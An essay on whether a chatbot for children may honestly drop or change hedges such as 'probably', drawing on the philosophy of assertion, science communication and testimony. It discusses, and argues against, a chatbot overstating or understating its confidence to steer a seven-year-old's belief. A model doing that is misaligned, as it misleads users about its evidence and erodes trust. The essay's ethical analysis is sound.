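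Nahar and colleagues found that people who strongly dislike uncertainty gave lower overall ratings to systems that abstain and were worse at telling true answers from false ones. A system that adapted to these users' preferences would abstain less for the people who most need it to.

Designers can't predict such effects from common sense. Microsoft's guidance for designers, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, recommends phrases like "I'm not sure, but it seems..." to reduce overreliance. It also warns that remedies for overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them in context with the system's actual users. For a homework helper, that means testing with children who are doing real assignments. The test should count the right answers they reject as well as the wrong ones they believe.

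## Is it honest to drop or change a hedge the listener will misread?

Suppose Tess, who is seven, asks a chatbot whether the church or the bridge in her village is older. The chatbot's best answer is the church, with a 70% chance of being right. "It's probably the church" would match the evidence. But Tess may hear "probably" as "definitely", or she may take the hesitation as a sign that the chatbot is unreliable and decide on the bridge.

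One view is that an honest speaker's words, including any hedge, must match the evidence, however the listener interprets them. A rival view is that honesty depends on the belief the words produce, so the chatbot may drop or exaggerate the hedge if this brings Tess closer to being 70% sure.

### What a plain answer claims

Many philosophers hold that people should assert, or plainly state as fact, only what they know. *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) supports this "knowledge norm" with evidence about which sentences sound odd. Its examples are about a guest leaving a party, but the same pattern holds for the church. "The church is older, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. "The church is older, I think, but I don't know" sounds fine. "The church is older, I think; indeed, I know it is" sounds odd again, because someone who knows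 doesn't need to hedge.

If this is right, a speaker who answers plainly presents herself as knowing the answer. If she hedges, she takes less responsibility for the answer because she has claimed weaker grounds for it. Telling Tess "It's the church" would misrepresent how good the chatbot's evidence is, even if the church turned out to be older.

Some philosophers dispute this norm and think that reasonable belief is enough for an assertion, and a person who is 70% sure of something may well believe it. Benton and van Elswyk also discuss Sanford Goldberg's proposal that the standard is usually knowledge but can rise or fall with what speaker and listener can expect each other to understand. In a pub quiz, everyone on the team knows that "It's the church" may be only a best guess. Tess has no such understanding with a chatbot, especially if she thinks it can look everything up. So even under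 Goldberg's standard, the chatbot has little excuse for dropping the hedge.

Giving a number changes what the speaker is claiming. "Probably" usually softens a claim about the buildings, but "There is a 70% chance that it's the church" can directly assert a probability. A well-calibrated system could have good grounds for that assertion, and people could test the figure by checking whether about 70% of such answers are right. This answer would suit many adults, but most seven-year-olds haven't learned percentages.

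### Judging words by the belief they leave

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), Stephen John denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. In *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (2023), Figdor explains John's reasons, then rejects his conclusion.

One of John's examples is a biology teacher who rejects evolution but teaches it accurately. Her pupils can still learn from her because what she teaches meets scientific standards. John concludes that listeners depend on the standards of the institution behind a speaker more than on the speaker's sincerity. This part of the argument suits chatbots well because it is unclear whether a language model has beliefs. Tess needs the system's plain answers to meet a high standard, whatever the model may believe.

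John also argues that accurate information can mislead people who misunderstand how science works. In 2009, leaked emails showed climate scientists discussing a "trick" to "hide the decline". *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (Moore, 2018) says the emails looked underhanded to outsiders but revealed nothing like fraud. An honest hedge can mislead the public in the same way if they take it as a sign of incompetence.

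John therefore allows experts to depart from strict honesty when the truth would be ineffective. He imagines a shepherd who sees one wolf and shouts that a pack is attacking. The townsfolk are misled about the number of wolves, but they correctly come to believe that the sheep are in danger. John calls this "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading. He still treats honesty as the default, and he forbids "wishful speaking", making poorly supported claims for purposes other than spreading knowledge.

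The chatbot can't use the shepherd's excuse. The shepherd knows that the sheep are in danger and lies only about a detail, but the chatbot doesn't know that the church is older. If it drops the hedge, there is a 30% chance that Tess ends up sure of something false. John's argument works much better for an answer such as "The Earth goes round the Sun", where "almost certainly" would only give a child a reason to doubt it. A company that dropped the hedge from the 70% answer because children like confident chatbots would be speaking wishfully by John's own standard.

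Judging words by their effects doesn't generally favour dropping hedges, either. The table gives invented figures for how sure Tess might be after hearing different answers.

| What the chatbot says | How Tess hears it | Her confidence in the church | Distance from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's the church." | As a fact | 95% | 25 points |
| "It's probably the church." | She ignores the hedge | 95% | 25 points |
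| "It's probably the church." | She distrusts hesitant speakers | 40% | 30 points |
| "I've no idea, but maybe the church." | As a fair guess | 70% | 0 points |

In this example, the wording that works best overstates the doubt, since a system that is 70% sure of its answer does have some idea. If Tess distrusted hesitant speakers, the same words might make her dismiss the answer completely. The designer would have to know how she reacts, and hardly anyone has tested how children react to a machine that hedges. A designer who guesses wrong gives Tess a false impression of the evidence without improving her belief. An accurate hedge at least informs anyone who can interpret it, such as an older brother reading over her shoulder.

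### Could the speaker admit to it?

Moore objects that well-leading can't work if the speaker tells the audience about it. It also depends on people already trusting the speaker, and it can do serious damage if they find out. Moore compares John's view with earlier medical practice. In a survey published in 1961, about 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves.

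This is paternalism, or deciding for other people what is good for them, and Kelsall rejects John's position on that ground in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*. John could answer that experts do this all the time. Moore quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who says that economists disagree about trade agreements in seminars but leave out the caveats in public. Openness also has drawbacks. A vague verbal hedge can lower trust in a figure, and a philosopher argues in Bangor University's *Why being open about science can make people trust it less* that some kinds of openness about research can lower trust too.

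Paternalism towards a seven-year-old is sometimes justified, but a chatbot's wording also reaches adults who struggle with numbers or read English as a second language, and they are entitled to weigh the evidence themselves. John condemns wishful speaking because it treats people's beliefs as tools for some other purpose. Figdor objects that well-leading does the same, though for a better purpose. Even the shepherd wants the townsfolk to believe him mainly so that they will save his sheep. This objection applies to children as well.

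A test from the philosopher Annette Baier helps separate harmless adjustments from harmful ones. Almassi (2025) explains in *Glass Hospitals* that, by this test, trust is morally corrupt if it depends on something that would destroy it once the trusting person found out. Friends who keep a surprise party secret pass the test, because the guest won't stop trusting them. If Tess learns at twelve that the chatbot used to tell her "I'm not sure" where it told adults "probably", she is unlikely to mind. But if she learns that it stated answers as facts when they had a 30% chance of being wrong, she will have good reason to doubt everything else it stated as fact.

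Almassi shares John's worry that openness can confuse people, but recommends that experts interpret what they know for each listener rather than deceive them. A doctor might discuss fears about vaccines at length with one parent but not raise them with another, because doing so might only worry that parent.

Changing a hedge can be this kind of interpretation. If Tess doesn't know the word "probably", the chatbot can honestly translate it as "I'm not sure". But if she understands "I'm not sure" and believes the answer anyway, a stronger hedge would overstate the chatbot's doubt in order to change what she does. The chatbot could instead honestly ask her to look for a date on the bridge before she decides.

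### A listener who can't screen speakers

Most adults can protect themselves a little by choosing whom to believe. Philosophers disagree about whether they have to. *Testimony and the Infant/Child Objection* (Lackey, 2005) gives the example of a passer-by who tells you there was a car accident a few blocks away. Reductionists think you are justified in believing this only if your experience gives you positive reasons to trust such a report. Elizabeth Fricker, for instance, argues that listeners must watch for signs that a speaker isn't trustworthy. Non-reductionists think you are justified as long as the report is in fact reliable and you have no unanswered reason to doubt it.

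Infants and small children can't gather and weigh the evidence that reductionists require, so reductionism seems to imply that a toddler isn't justified in believing her father when he says the oven is hot. Non-reductionists have often counted this infant and child objection in their favour, but Lackey argues that a version of it also works against them. A toddler who can't recognise a reason for doubt has no unanswered doubts, but only in the trivial sense that an inanimate object has none. The objection therefore can't settle which theory is right.

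These theories cover when a listener is justified, not what a speaker owes, so it doesn't follow from them that a speaker must take more care when the listener can't. If reductionism is true and toddlers can't meet its demands, a toddler's belief is unjustified however careful her father is. Non-reductionism comes closer to supporting that conclusion, because a listener who can't come up with doubts of her own depends almost entirely on the reliability of what she hears.

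The argument still lacks a moral premise. A plausible one is that anyone who invites a dependent person's trust must take care not to misuse it. This clearly applies to a company that sells a homework helper for seven-year-olds, but less clearly if Tess has borrowed her mother's phone and opened a chatbot meant for adults.

The whole burden does not pass from the child to the speaker, either. Some philosophers answer the objection by pointing to the adults around a child, who choose what she hears and correct some of the mistakes. Moore describes adults similarly relying on "trust proxies", such as journalists, public inquiries and campaign groups, to judge experts for them. Tess's teacher could be her proxy if the company disclosed how the chatbot phrases uncertainty and how often its plain answers are wrong. Disclosure would also weaken the complaint about secrecy, since the adults responsible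 for Tess would know about the policy and could object to it.

Tess is seven, though, and children her age notice when a speaker hesitates, and they stop following a machine they have seen make several mistakes. She can reasonably do some of the work, such as looking for a date on a bridge, but she can't reasonably be expected to estimate how often a chatbot is right when nobody tells her which answers were wrong.

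### Hedges that protect the speaker

A hedge can be literally accurate and still not help the listener. Van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony* argues that hedges are meant to alert listeners to a risk. He reasons that a habit of speech survives only if it benefits listeners as well as speakers. If hedges only protected a speaker's reputation, listeners would gain nothing from them and would have a reason to suspect deception. He contrasts hedges with openings like "Don't hold me to this, but...", which refuse responsibility without indicating how good the speaker's evidence is.

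Van Elswyk also argues that a listener may believe a plain answer outright if nothing else counts against it, but that a hedged answer entitles her only to a weaker belief. On this view, if the chatbot tells Tess "probably the church" and she believes it outright, she has believed more than she was entitled to, so the mistake looks like hers. Yet the company may have known that many seven-year-olds would make it. By hedging every answer, the company could shift the blame for every error to the listener.

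Someone who favours literal hedges can reply that dropping them doesn't help Tess either. A plain answer makes the company fully responsible for a mistake, but that protects her only if she, or someone acting for her, can hold the company to account.

An experiment by Pesch and Koenig (2018), in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, suggests that when an adult doesn't deliver what she offered, young children rely less on her promises but still believe what she tells them. A woman offered 75 three- and four-year-olds the chance to wait for better art supplies and stickers. She brought them for one group. For another she came back with nothing and apologised, and for a third she kept the best ones for herself and brought others. She then left each child with a marshmallow and promised a second if the child waited. In the first group, 72% of the children waited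 the full 15 minutes, compared with 40% and 28% in the other two. Children in those two groups also shared less with her, but her behaviour didn't affect whether they asked her where objects were hidden or believed what she said.

The children may have been sensible to believe the woman, since someone who runs out of crayons can still know where a key is. She had broken a promise rather than made a false claim about the world, so the result is only indirect evidence about confident mistakes. It shows that a child can hold something against a speaker and still believe her.

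### Simple answers that are also true

The chatbot has options besides a hedge that Tess misreads and a plain answer that claims too much. Figdor points out that a less precise statement needn't be dishonest. If the chatbot is confident that both buildings are more than 300 years old, it can say, "They're both very old." That is simple and true, though Tess will notice that it doesn't answer her question.

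"I don't know. Let's look it up" is also true, because a 70% chance falls short of knowledge on most accounts. Tess doesn't have to interpret a probability, and she won't form a false belief about the church. The drawback, as with any abstention, is that the chatbot withholds a fairly good guess from her.

The chatbot's wording also has to match what it has found. If it has already found two sources that disagree, it should tell her so, because "Let's look it up" would be a pretence. "Nobody knows" would be simple but false if the parish records give both dates. "It's not clear" is also false when the facts are settled and only the chatbot is unsure. More honest wording needn't make the hedge less useful. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, "I'm not sure" made people's final answers more accurate, while "It's not clear" had no reliable effect.

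The chatbot can also share its guess in words a seven-year-old knows: "Let's check the dates. My guess is the church." Suggesting the check first may help, because a child who hears "the church" first may stop listening.

### How would Tess learn what "probably" means?

If everyone dropped the hedges that children misread, children would have fewer chances to learn them, which is a good reason to use some words that are slightly too hard for the listener, as parents do all the time. But Tess also hears hedges from other people. Van Elswyk cites research which found that, in some settings, people hedge about every fifteen seconds as they share information. A chatbot that says "I don't know" instead of "probably" won't take away many of her chances to learn, unless she talks to it more than to people.

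To learn what a hedge means, Tess has to hear it and also find out which answers were right. A chatbot could teach her the difference between "I think" and "I know" if it said "I think" only when it had about a 70% chance of being right and "I know" only when it was nearly certain, and if they checked the answers together.

Ten questions wouldn't be enough for this, because about 15% of children would see nine or ten of the "I think" answers turn out right and might conclude that "I think" is as reliable as "I know". No one seems to have directly tested whether such practice works. A test could safely use questions about old churches and bridges, but questions about which berries are safe to eat should not be used to teach children what "probably" means.
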